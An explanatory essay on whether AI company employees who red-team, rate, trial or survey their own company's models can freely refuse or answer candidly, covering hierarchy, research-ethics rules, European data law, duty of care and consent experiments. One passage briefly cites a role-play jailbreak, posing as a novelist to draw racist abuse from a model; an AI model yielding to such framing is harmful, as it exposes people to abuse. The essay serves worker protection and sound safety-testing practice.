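# Consent and pressure when AI company staff test and rate their own company's models

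## What AI companies ask their own staff to test and rate

Before an AI company releases a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an image generator), people have to test it, and many of them work for the company. They attack the model to find its weak points, score its answers, use it in their daily work, or fill in a questionnaire about what it can do. An employee who does any of this for their own company's model is a staff evaluator. Software companies have tested products on their own staff for decades, but with AI models, much of the testing consists of drawing out unpleasant text and images, and managers may treat the staff's opinions as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The person who asks an employee to help often has a say in that employee's pay, promotion or standing.

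### Four kinds of request

The best-known kind of testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output so that the company can fix the weakness. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the name to US military wargames in which some of the country's own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Someone who red-teams an AI model may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, type what such a person would type, and judge how harmful the answer is. Some of the work is milder. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed an engineer in China whose team tests an app for trying on clothes and makeup virtually. The team splits up the attacks each day, floods the app with commands and tricky questions, and reports where it needs fixing.

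Rating means labeling or scoring content or model outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employs "AI tutors" whose tasks include rating responses to prompts. Some xAI workers told Business Insider they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that twelve current and former workers regularly encountered sexually explicit material.

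Dogfooding is the industry's term for having employees use an unreleased product and report on it. Business Insider, which had seen the email, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked all employees in February 2023 to spend two to four hours that week on Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT. (TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* and Neowin reported two to four hours a day, which looks like a misreading.) Fortune (2023) reported that about 80,000 Google employees had tested Bard by the time it opened to the public in March.

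A capability survey asks staff what a model can do, and their answers are used as evidence in a safety decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on one in its February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, wrote that the answers of 16 employees were Anthropic's main basis for judging that its model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

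These requests burden employees in different ways. Red-teaming and rating can expose them to disturbing material for hours. Trial use mostly takes time. A capability survey may take only minutes, but employees are giving an opinion on a question to which the company would much prefer one answer.

### People hired to test and people asked to help

Some staff evaluators test and rate models as their main job, while others are engineers or office workers who do it on top of their own work. Ren and colleagues spoke to 17 people, including five internal red-teamers, three engineers who also red-teamed, and a product manager whose job included red-teaming. The rest were outsourced testers, university researchers and an outside expert. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a similar mix across the industry, with companies increasingly giving red-teaming to teams of policy analysts, product managers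 and subject experts. Some of these people have never learned the terms for attacks on models, and they have to divide their attention between red-teaming and product releases.

A specialist took the job knowing roughly what it involved and usually works alongside people who do the same thing. An engineer who helps for a day may have neither advantage, and still has their own work to do afterwards, which may be a lot. In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described development pushes of more than 90 hours a week, lasting for weeks.

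Even people hired to test and rate models may be given new duties that their original agreement does not cover. In April 2025 a company lawyer told xAI's tutors that the company wanted to collect their faces and voices to train animated companions, such as a flirtatious avatar called Ani. Someone who had agreed to rate a chatbot's answers had not agreed to provide this data. Gizmodo, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that workers were "compelled" to hand it over.

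### Why companies turn to their own employees

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) lists employees as one source of testers, along with contracted experts, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users.

One reason companies use their own staff is secrecy. A company that has not yet announced a model wants few people to see it, and its employees are already bound to confidentiality. They may also know things about the model that almost nobody else can. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm inside the two companies about models that most outsiders had never used. The same confidentiality also restricts employees. Gillespie and colleagues point out that in-house red-teamers may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaking corporate norms or a legally binding agreement.

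Speed is another reason companies ask their own staff. Google sent its Bard request when Microsoft was drawing attention for its investment in OpenAI, and one email could reach the entire workforce. Hiring an outside firm takes longer, and companies often leave testing late, when their own employees are the easiest people to ask. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red-teaming happened after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release.

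Staff also tend to understand how the models work. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since engineers may have little training in the languages, cultures, history or law that can determine whether an answer is harmful. Using staff also avoids the expense of a dedicated red team, which smaller companies may not be able to afford. Borrowing an engineer for a day produces no invoice, so the work can look free to the manager who asks for it.

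### How hierarchy works on the person who is asked

Suppose a manager asks a team of twelve to spend Friday trying to make the company's new model write abuse such as threats, slurs and sexual humiliation. The manager is friendly and explains why the test matters. All twelve say yes. The manager has learned very little about whether they are willing, because each of them had other reasons to agree.

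The most obvious reason staff may find it hard to refuse is that their manager writes their performance reviews. Gillespie and colleagues observe that in-house red-teamers typically have secure, full-time jobs but "may not be in a position to refuse" a request. Their jobs can also become less secure. Meta cut 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs, in the spring of 2026 and moved another 7,000 people to new roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Employees who have just seen colleagues laid off will probably feel less free to decline an optional task. Google had carried out mass layoffs shortly before the Bard email, and Maxwell and Langley (2023) report in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* that employees complained about the timing. They did so openly on internal channels, however,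 which is some evidence that employees who are used to arguing with leadership can continue to do so after layoffs.

Companies sometimes explicitly link testing to performance reviews. Meta gave its staff a new AI agent in September 2026 and dropped performance-linked incentives for using it, according to ClawBeat's *Meta Pushes Its New AI Agent on Employees* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. While such an incentive is in place, an employee who skips the trial risks a worse performance review as well as disappointing the product team.

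Stock and visas make losing the job worse. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares that they receive in installments over several years, and an employee who leaves early usually forfeits the rest. At a fast-growing AI company, the remaining shares can be worth more than the salary. Foreign staff may also lose their right to stay in the country. A worker on the US H-1B visa who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. If three of the twelve hold that visa, the manager's friendly question puts more pressure on them than on the other nine, and the manager may not even know who they are. It is reasonable to infer from the contracts and visa rules that stock and visas affect what staff evaluators agree to, but the inference is not based on a measurement of the effect.

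Other pressures come from the employee's own values. Many people join an AI company because they believe in what it is trying to do, and turning down a safety test can feel like letting the public down. Managers can use that belief to press employees to agree. *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk's AI girlfriend*, a press account of the Journal's story, reports that some xAI tutors who balked at providing their faces and voices were told it was "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". Loyalty to colleagues creates similar pressure. Someone else usually has to do the task an employee refuses, so a considerate person might well agree to unpleasant work to spare a coworker. A red-teamer at a Chinese company told Ren and colleagues that men on her team who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography had moved or left, and that managers gradually gave the work to women instead.

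Testers can be pressured just as quietly about what they find. One tester told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss "subtly hinted" that the red team should let the defending team win, to save trouble later. The tester was a vendor worker, employed by an outside contractor with a client to please. An employee's boss has no such client, but can give the same hint and back it up in the employee's next performance review.

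Group size also affects how easily staff can decline unnoticed. A chief executive's email to the whole company carries great authority, but nobody notices if one person in 80,000 never opens Bard, while everyone in a team of twelve can see who didn't take part.

### Coercion, undue influence, consent and candor

The vocabulary for these pressures comes largely from research ethics, particularly the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that a US national commission published in 1979. The commission wrote it with patients and other research subjects in mind. A major difference is that employees have already agreed, for a salary, to do much of what a manager asks. The report's definitions still help distinguish pressures that feel alike to the person under them.

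Coercion is getting agreement by threatening harm, such as loss of a job. The manager would be coercing the twelve by telling them that anyone who skipped Friday would not get a place on the launch team. Telling employees that giving up their face and voice is a job requirement comes close to coercion, because it implies that anyone who refuses is failing at the job.

Undue influence is getting agreement through an improper reward, or through authority that makes refusal hard. A manager could do it by offering a large enough bonus, or by asking for a show of hands in a meeting and watching who responds. In early 2026, xAI asked employees for their own tax returns as training data and promised $420 to those who gave them, but had not paid two months later, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). Because $420 is hardly enough to override a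 well-paid engineer's judgment, the greater concern is that the offer came from their employer.

These definitions don't fully capture what people experience. Suppose an engineer is sure that saying no will hurt her review, but her manager has never considered penalizing her. The Belmont Report wouldn't count this as coercion, because its definition requires a deliberate threat. Yet she is no freer to refuse than if her manager had threatened her. A company that checks only for threats will therefore miss much of the problem.

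Informed consent is agreement from a person who knows what the task involves, understands it, and is free to say no. For the Friday test, the twelve would need to hear what sort of abuse they will be reading, for how long, whether anyone will keep transcripts under their names, and what happens to those who decline or who stop at lunchtime. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported. US staff cannot opt out, according to RTÉ. Meta told its employees about the software but did not ask for their consent. The manager of the twelve did ask, but if nobody on the team could in practice say no, asking was mostly a courtesy.

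Candor means saying what one believes about the model, including what managers would rather not hear. This becomes difficult after the test, when the manager wants to know whether the model is ready. For example, an engineer might pose as a novelist and get the model to write vicious racist abuse. Filing that result as a minor issue because the launch is on Thursday would fall short of candor, even if the engineer did not lie.

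### What pressure can affect, and how little anyone has observed

Pressure to take part in testing can affect people's freedom to refuse, their honesty and their health. Someone who could not get out of a testing session may type a few half-hearted prompts and report that the model held up well, which gives the company a false picture. Someone who slept badly afterwards may keep quiet about it for the same reasons that made it hard to say no. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming puts a particular burden on testers' health because they play the attacker and help create the disturbing material, while content moderators mainly review what others have made.

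Few studies observe AI company staff directly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews with 22 practitioners, and says fieldwork is hard to arrange because companies do much of their red-teaming in private. Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, say their essay does not draw on any particular empirical study or internal company information. On mental health, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) calls the psychological research on red-teamers limited, and the survey of content workers in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) did not record who employed them. Ren and colleagues come closest to studying AI company staff, but all their interviews concern work in China, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Much of what follows therefore has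 to come from neighboring fields.

AI companies could find out much more easily than outsiders whether their staff have ever felt unable to turn down a testing request. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude, recruiting them through internal channels and direct outreach. Asking about testing requests would take little more effort, though staff would need good reason to trust that nobody could trace their answers.

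## Working out whether the task is a job duty, volunteering or research

A manager who asks an employee to test a model may be assigning work, asking a favor, or running a study with the employee as a participant. All three requests can look the same, for example a friendly email with a sign-up link. But an employee can't normally refuse part of her job without hurting her standing. She should be able to turn down a favor without losing anything, and under research ethics she has the right to leave a study partway through. The company therefore has to work out which kind of request it is making before it asks, and then tell its staff.

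### Three questions for whoever plans the task

No regulator prescribes the procedure below, which combines ideas from research ethics, data protection and employment law.

1. Is the data about the model or about the employee? An employee whose behavior, health or performance the company sets out to study is a research participant. Taking part has to be voluntary, whatever the job description contains.
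2. Is the task within the job the person accepted? If the data is about the model, and the employee took the job knowing that it involved this kind of testing, the task is a duty. A manager can assign it without asking for consent, but has to make it reasonably safe.
3. What happens if they refuse? A task outside the job is volunteering only if people can say no and lose nothing. If refusing costs someone a bonus or a place on the launch team, the company has really added to the job, and it should admit this and renegotiate.

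One person's tasks can fall into different categories on the same day. A red-teamer's job may require her to attack the model in the morning, but she may be free to ignore a questionnaire about her sleep that afternoon.

A duty that managers describe as optional is probably the worst arrangement. Employees who believe them may decline the task and find out at their next performance review that it was required. Their colleagues will then be suspicious when the company runs a study that really is voluntary.

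### Data from a worker and data about a worker

Many machine-learning researchers hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online such as labeling pictures or writing sentences, and have had trouble deciding whom the resulting data is about. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) asked when these workers count as "human subjects" under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people. Some institutions treated all crowdworkers as subjects, and others hardly any. The paper cites a count in which only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 mentioned review or exemption by an ethics board.

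Whether a task counts as human subjects research depends largely on whether the researcher obtains information about the person doing it. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by dealing with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that a crowdworker who labels training data is generally not a human subject. For example, someone who marks the verbs in a sentence gives the researchers information about the sentence rather than about themselves.

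Kaushik and colleagues argue that the same activity should fall into the same category no matter who does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, so researchers and crowdworkers who label data are either all subjects or all part of the research team. They place both groups on the team, because nobody thinks that a scientist who labels her own data is experimenting on herself. The labels are also a tool for the research, not the evidence under study. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

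Crowdworkers become research subjects when researchers study their behavior. In one experiment the paper describes, some workers wrote questions about a passage for $0.15 each, while others earned a further $0.15 for every question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the setup changed people's work. A company that offered a bonus to half of its red-teamers, to see whether they would find more weaknesses, would be running much the same kind of experiment.

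The symmetry argument also applies well to staff evaluators, who already work for the company that builds the model. But misclassifying them could do more harm than misclassifying crowdworkers, whose names a researcher may never learn. A manager might recognize an employee's transcripts from her phrasing.

Red-teaming logs are hard to classify because they contain information about both the model and the testers. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a project in which crowdworkers tried to get unsafe responses out of a chatbot. The attacks provided data about the chatbot, but the researchers also categorized the offensive language that people used. Someone could use this to infer which workers were inclined to write abuse, or were good at it. Suppose a manager keeps the transcripts of a Friday red-teaming session under the testers' names. The transcripts show how the model failed, but also which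 engineer wrote the cruelest slurs and who gave up after twenty minutes. If the manager later uses them to study what makes a good attacker, the testers become research participants without having been asked.

The paper describes a similar loophole. One team collects data from workers and releases it without their names, and a second team, which had no contact with the workers, studies it. It may be that neither project needs ethical review, although a single team doing both would need it. For example, researchers have trained models on existing question-answering datasets to predict which anonymous worker wrote a given text. Kaushik and colleagues want the rule to cover the release of data as well as its analysis, and they want ethics boards to consider connected studies together. A company could apply the same idea by deciding at the start how it will use its testing logs, and going back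 to staff if it later thinks of another use.

Data that a company collects only for its model can still expose the people who supplied it. Meta had promised to use the keystrokes and clicks it logged from its staff only to train AI. Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that, after a petition gathered more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for permanent exclusion. According to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*, Meta paused the program on June 22, 2026, after it had let the whole company see sensitive data. Planners therefore need to ask what the data is for and who will be able to read it.

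### Four employees, four answers

A salaried red-teamer who joined the company to attack models produces data about the model, and her manager can assign that work because she agreed to do it. The limits of her agreement are less clear. Someone who joined to test whether a chatbot gives advice on fraud has not obviously agreed to spend weeks on descriptions of child abuse, even if the company calls both red-teaming. A change that large should count as a new request, which she can decline. The request for the xAI tutors' faces and voices is easier to judge because it was plainly outside the job, and a recording of someone's face identifies that person, whatever the company does with it.

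An engineer who gets an email asking her to try an unreleased chatbot for two hours is usually volunteering. A company can reasonably make a little trial use part of everyone's job, as long as it says so and gives people the time. When the chief executive makes the request, as happened with Google's Bard, staff may not be sure whether it is voluntary or part of their job. The data may also include information about the staff themselves, since people type personal things into chatbots. A product team that reads the conversations to see where the chatbot went wrong is studying the chatbot, but managers who get a weekly table of who used it and for how long are monitoring staff, and can see that the engineer didn't take part if she ignored the email.

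Respondents to a capability survey are probably not research participants, because the questions are about the model. Kaushik and colleagues quote the ethics board of Whittier College, which says that interviews about "things, products, or policies" may fall outside the definition, and gives the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. But they also quote Loyola University's board, which counts survey and interview respondents as human subjects if the researchers intend to publish the data. Loyola might therefore require review of a published survey like Anthropic's even if Whittier would not.

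For a researcher who works with the model every day, giving an expert opinion on it is a normal part of the job. But some survey questions are also about the employee. "Could this model do a junior researcher's work?" is about the model, while "How many hours did it save you last week?" is partly about the respondent, who may wonder whether a high number will lead to her team losing a position. A company can make people fill in the survey but can't make them answer sincerely, so it loses little by letting them skip it.

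A trial of staff productivity or wellbeing is research even if it only involves office software. Suppose a company gives half of a department an AI assistant for two months, withholds it from the other half, and compares their output and stress. The company is studying the employees, so they are research participants. *Employees as Research Participants*, an article in *IRB: Ethics & Human Research*, describes employees as vulnerable in research at their workplace and argues that joining, refusing or withdrawing should not affect promotion, performance evaluation or other benefits.

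Employers also often try out new tools without running a study, and they don't need everyone's permission to change the software. Few people would object if managers looked at a department's total output before renewing a license. The case for making the trial voluntary gets stronger as the measurements become more personal, and it is very strong if the company wants to know whether its red-teamers have nightmares.

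### What US research rules require, and why they rarely apply

The federal Common Rule (45 CFR 46) requires an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research with people, to approve a study unless it is exempt. Researchers must give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, and must minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence. They must also tell participants that they can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to.

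In its guidance on these requirements, HHS defines coercion and undue influence much as the Belmont Report does, and warns that undue influence can be subtle, as when students feel pressure because everyone else in the class is taking part. HHS considers the issues with employees "essentially identical" to those with students. Employees may worry that refusing will cost them a raise, or hope that agreeing will lead to a promotion, and they tend to defer to an employer as an authority figure. This concerns HHS even if the employee only perceives an effect on her career, so the guidance also covers an engineer whose manager never considered penalizing her. Training slides by the Office of Human Subjects Research (2026) go further and include perceived threats in the definition of coercion. The HHS guidance is not binding and predates the 2018 revision of the rule, but HHS says it still reflects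 its general thinking.

The rule lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people as groups who may be especially vulnerable to these pressures, but it does not list employees. An earlier version also included pregnant women. The regulation gives no reason for leaving employees out. The reason may be partly historical. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, the rule followed abuses in biomedical and behavioral research, and medicine has a fairly clear line between research staff and participants. Another possible reason is that employees are vulnerable only in some situations. ACRP's *Consent Process Best Practices for Special Populations to Reduce Perceived Pressure* (2021) gives the example of college students, who may be vulnerable when their own professors recruit them but not in other research. Similarly, a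 well-paid engineer is not generally disadvantaged but may be vulnerable when her boss asks her to take part.

The list begins with "such as", so ethics boards can extend it. Iowa State University's *Vulnerable Populations* (2023) has separate guidance on subordinates, including employees, and suggests ways to protect them. Higgins (2013), in training slides for researchers, noted that the regulations do not explicitly protect employees, but that a federal handbook for review boards includes them among its "special classes".

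Most testing at AI companies falls outside the Common Rule. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, and research at institutions that agree to follow it. A company that tests its own model with its own money usually meets neither condition. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a test of whether next week's model will write threats may help only one company with one product. Even if the company publishes the results, the data may not be about a person, which the rule also requires. The rule is more likely to apply when a company takes federal money for a study of its staff, or runs one with a university that has to follow the rule.

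A staff survey that falls under the rule may still qualify for an exemption. HHS lists several ways to qualify, including recording the answers so that nobody can readily identify the respondents. A survey can also qualify if disclosing the answers would not damage respondents' employability or reputation, among other things. An engineer's signed opinion that her employer's best model is too dangerous to release could damage both. If respondents are identifiable, a survey can also qualify through a board's limited review of how the researchers protect respondents' privacy.

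US Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 forbids military superiors to influence their subordinates' decisions about taking part in research. Superiors must also stay away while researchers recruit members of their unit or obtain their consent, though they can join the study themselves at a separate session. If a study involves more than minimal risk and recruits people in groups, an ombudsman must be present to check that participation is voluntary. The instruction doesn't bind an AI company testing its own model. But the military has a much stricter hierarchy than any software company, so if it can keep commanders out of recruitment and consent sessions, an AI company can probably keep managers out too.

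### Employee consent under European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to ordinary company work whether or not it is research. It covers information relating to an identifiable person, which probably includes a red-teaming transcript with the tester's name on it. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. Consent is one, but employers can rarely rely on it.

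The European Data Protection Board (2020) says in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* that employees depend on their employer, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse consent without fearing or facing some disadvantage. The Board doubts that an employee could respond freely to a request to allow cameras in the workplace, or even to fill out assessment forms. It concludes that employers should not use consent as their legal ground for most data processing at work.

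The Board allows exceptions when neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew plans to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. An AI company recording a red-teaming session for a training video could similarly let people who would rather not appear do the same work in another room.

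National regulators have acted on this view. The Greek authority holds that employees' consent cannot be regarded as freely given because the parties are so unequal, according to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*. It also bars employers from switching to another legal ground after someone withdraws consent. A company that asks for consent only out of politeness, and would use the data anyway, could therefore create a legal problem for itself. The same authority fined the accounting firm PwC over its handling of employee data, according to Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*.

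These rules cover personal data, so they don't stop a manager from assigning red-teaming to a red-teamer, or an engineer from volunteering for it. If the company keeps records that identify the tester, it will usually need a legal ground other than consent, such as a legitimate interest in testing its product. The Board adds that even with valid consent, a company must still keep its use of the data fair, necessary and proportionate.

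### The employer's duty of care

An employer has to take reasonable care of its workers' safety whether or not they agreed to the task. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man was drilling rock for a railway contractor while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger and kept working, and a stone fell on him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had not accepted the risk merely by carrying on with his job.

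Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and the British regulator expects them to assess the risk of work-related stress. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 fits AI testing less well because its general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employee who can't sleep after a week of reading torture scenes would have difficulty relying on it. A US company should still address the problem.

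Suppose an engineer volunteers for a day of red-teaming and signs a form acknowledging that the material may upset her. The form is a useful warning, but the company still has to consider how much she should see and what help she may need, just as it would if her manager had assigned the work.

### Whether research ethics belongs in paid work

An experienced manager might find much of this overdone. People accept a salary for work they would often rather not do, and accountants don't sign consent forms before the annual audit. Raters and red-teamers help to carry out the research, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, so protections for research participants seem irrelevant. If every test needed formal consent, companies might also do less safety testing.

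In *Informed consent and dual purpose research*, Ilgen and Bell (2001) argued that journals should not rely on informed consent alone to check that research treats people ethically. They warned that refusing to consider ethical research that lacked consent could itself have serious consequences. In a separate study that year, they showed the same plans for workplace research to ethics board members, managers, employees, and university faculty who did not sit on such boards. The board members differed from the other groups on how risky the studies would be without informed consent and how feasible they were. The study measured only opinions about research plans, and it long predates AI red-teaming. Still, it suggests that a company should ask some of its employees what they would want a say in, and not leave that entirely to an ethics committee.

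The manager is right about ordinary duties. A red-teamer doesn't need to sign a consent form for each week's routine work, and the three questions don't require one. But people who fall outside the research rules may still need protection. Kaushik and colleagues say that such workers can face risks to their wellbeing and autonomy, and that employment and workplace safety rules should protect them. The accountant's case is also different because she knew about the audit when she took the job, and it is unlikely to distress her.

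Employment rules do not cover everything either. When a company says that its staff volunteered to test a model, or cites their opinions as evidence that the model is safe, it assumes they were free to decline or to give a different opinion. A contract that requires them to do the work is not evidence that they had that freedom.

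## Asking staff to take part so that they can refuse

When a company makes a task optional, a manager often asks the team for volunteers and adds that anyone is free to say no. Experiments on consent suggest that many people asked this way will say yes even though they would rather not take part.

### How readily people agree to an unwelcome request

Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, ran three experiments with American police searches in mind, since most of these rest on the person's consent. Researchers asked some participants to allow an intrusive search, for example by unlocking their phone and handing it over so that someone could read their web search history. Others only imagined the request and predicted what they would do. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who imagined the request said they would allow the search, while 92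 percent of those who were actually asked allowed it. The gap was similar for bag searches in a second experiment, and it remained in a third even when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

Participants also underestimated how many others would comply. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that in one experiment, people who imagined the request guessed that 44 percent would comply, and those who had just faced it guessed 67 percent. The true figure was 95 percent. Bohns recalled that the team had expected nobody to hand over a phone, and that two weeks went by before the first person refused.

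The research assistant who asked for the phone was a stranger with no say over anyone's pay, and people still found it hard to refuse. Refusing a manager is awkward in the same way, and the manager also reviews the employee's performance. But the 92 percent is not an estimate of how many employees would agree to a day of red-teaming. Participants had to answer on the spot, and the university setting may have made an odd request seem safe. An employee can often think about it overnight, and may have turned her manager down before without any trouble. She also has more reason to refuse a day of reading abuse than participants had to refuse a brief phone search.

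Managers may not notice how hard it is for staff to refuse. In an interview on GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, Bohns described her survey of nearly a thousand graduate students in science and engineering about unwanted romantic interest from colleagues. Students who had been turned down thought refusing had been fairly easy for the other person, but those who had refused someone disagreed, and some had avoided the colleague afterwards. Romantic interest is very different from a request to red-team a model, but a manager who has always found the team relaxed about saying no may be making the same mistake.

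### Who asks, and how

University rules for studies of employees are the closest available guidance. They vary between institutions and, as *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* points out, contain little about employees who also help to run the study. AI companies can still use parts of them for optional testing.

The company first has to choose who sends the request. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* strongly discourages researchers from recruiting their own employees. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) recommends that someone with no supervisory role do the recruiting. It also favors a notice that interested people can answer over approaching coworkers one by one, and advises leaving familiar names off the invitation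 if they aren't needed. For the Friday test, a coordinator in another department could post an open call to several teams. This will probably attract fewer but keener people, which affects the data. If the company needs particular skills, the coordinator can write to individuals, as long as their managers aren't involved.

Google did almost the opposite with Bard in 2023, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the entire staff to test it. According to TechRadar, he wrote that he would "appreciate" it if everyone "contributed in a deeper way". An engineer with a deadline that week could reasonably have wondered whether this was an invitation or an instruction. But the request came by email, the task was mild, and a refusal was hard to notice among so many people. Refusals would also have done little harm to the testing, since thousands of internal and external testers were already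 using Bard, as Business Insider reported. Google could easily have added a sentence telling people that they could skip the test if they were busy.

But such a sentence may not make people feel much freer. In earlier phone experiments, telling participants they could refuse without penalty did not make them feel more able to do so. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, suspected that people know they are allowed to refuse but can't think of a polite way to do it. They had research assistants ask students to unlock and hand over their phones. Half the students heard that they could refuse if they liked, and the other half heard that they should say "I'd rather not" if they wanted to refuse.

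The second group felt freer to refuse, scoring 4.71 on a seven-point scale against 4.25 in the first experiment (174 students), and 4.83 against 4.51 in the second (323 participants). Fewer of them handed over their phones, 70 percent against 80 in the first experiment and 78 against 83 in the second, but these differences could be due to chance. A pilot with 38 people had found a much larger drop, from 95 to 58 percent, which the two experiments did not reproduce. The experiments did not vary the power of the person asking, and Schlund and colleagues acknowledge that a script may not be enough for someone with less power than the requester.

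*3 Ways to Make a Request That Doesn't Feel Coercive* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) also advises managers to give people until the next day to answer and to ask for replies by email, so that people have time to write and rewrite a refusal. Both are easy to do, and both remove the pressure to answer on the spot that participants faced in the phone experiments.

The company should still put in writing that refusing has no penalty. David Resnik argues in *Employees as Research Participants* that consent documents and other messages to employees should state clearly that taking part will not affect their employment benefits. Even if the statement doesn't make an engineer feel freer to refuse, she can point to it if she does refuse and her manager writes in her next review that she wasn't a team player.

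### What the invitation discloses

People differ in what upsets them, so an employee can't decide whether to take part in a test described only as "sensitive content". She needs to know the subject (racist abuse, sexual violence, instructions for suicide), whether she will read, see or hear it, and for how long. She also needs to know who will keep the records and what the company will do with them. Stanford University's *Use of Employees or Laboratory Personnel as Research Subjects* asks researchers to give employees the same consent process as any other participant. A researcher could easily explain less to a colleague, assuming she already knows how the company works.

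Describing the material by category is usually enough. People learn more from a sample, but it also shows the material to those who are about to refuse, so the coordinator should offer it separately to anyone who wants it.

xAI's experience shows how a company can disclose a good deal and still leave its staff with little choice. In the spring of 2025 it sent a waiver to its human data team, which trains the chatbot Grok, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post report. The company asked employees to pledge to work with profane content, including sexual material. It warned that what they saw might be "disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". Some were alarmed, because they had joined to help shape how Grok responds to users. Over the next few months, according to one manager, the team began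 to hear a great deal of sexual audio, some of it from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

The warning described the possible harm honestly, and more directly than many companies would have. But it covered "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive" material together, so someone willing to rate crude jokes had to accept violence as well. The Post's account mentions no other work for people who declined. Bohns and Schlund (2021) argue that the traditional legal understanding of consent is incomplete inside organizations. A waiver like this one illustrates the problem, because a signature shows that the employee received the warning but not that she could have done her job without signing.

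xAI handled new hires better in one respect. A human resources note told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. A candidate who says no may lose the offer, but she hasn't yet left her old job or come to depend on the new salary. Companies that expect to need such work should ask at this stage, and name the kinds of content.

### What else there is to do, and who learns of a refusal

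An employee who declines a test needs other work to do during it. If she has to sit at her desk while everyone else works on the launch, declining has put her at a disadvantage. The other task should be about as useful and as visible as the test. She could, for instance, check whether the model handles dates correctly or red-team it for bad tax advice. Letting people choose among several subjects is better still, because someone who can't face testing the model on sexual violence may be willing to test it on fraud, and choosing fraud doesn't look like a refusal.

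Both tasks should also earn the same pay and credit. A bonus for the disturbing work can push people who need the money to accept, and anyone who refuses earns less than her colleagues. If the company still thinks it fair to pay extra for harder work, it should keep the amount modest. Northeastern University warns against paying participants in company perks or branded merchandise, because this may suggest that taking part is connected to their employment.

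Employees can refuse most safely if their manager never learns who refused. Northeastern advises researchers to arrange studies so that people who have a relationship with the participants don't know who took part, for example by having a third party remove names from the data. It also warns that if interviews are held in a spare office that everyone walks past, others can see who is taking part. The same is true of a red-teaming session in a glass meeting room, and people could do that work from home instead. WCG's *Employees as Research Participants*, advice from a company that runs ethics boards, adds that the consent form should describe any limits on confidentiality.

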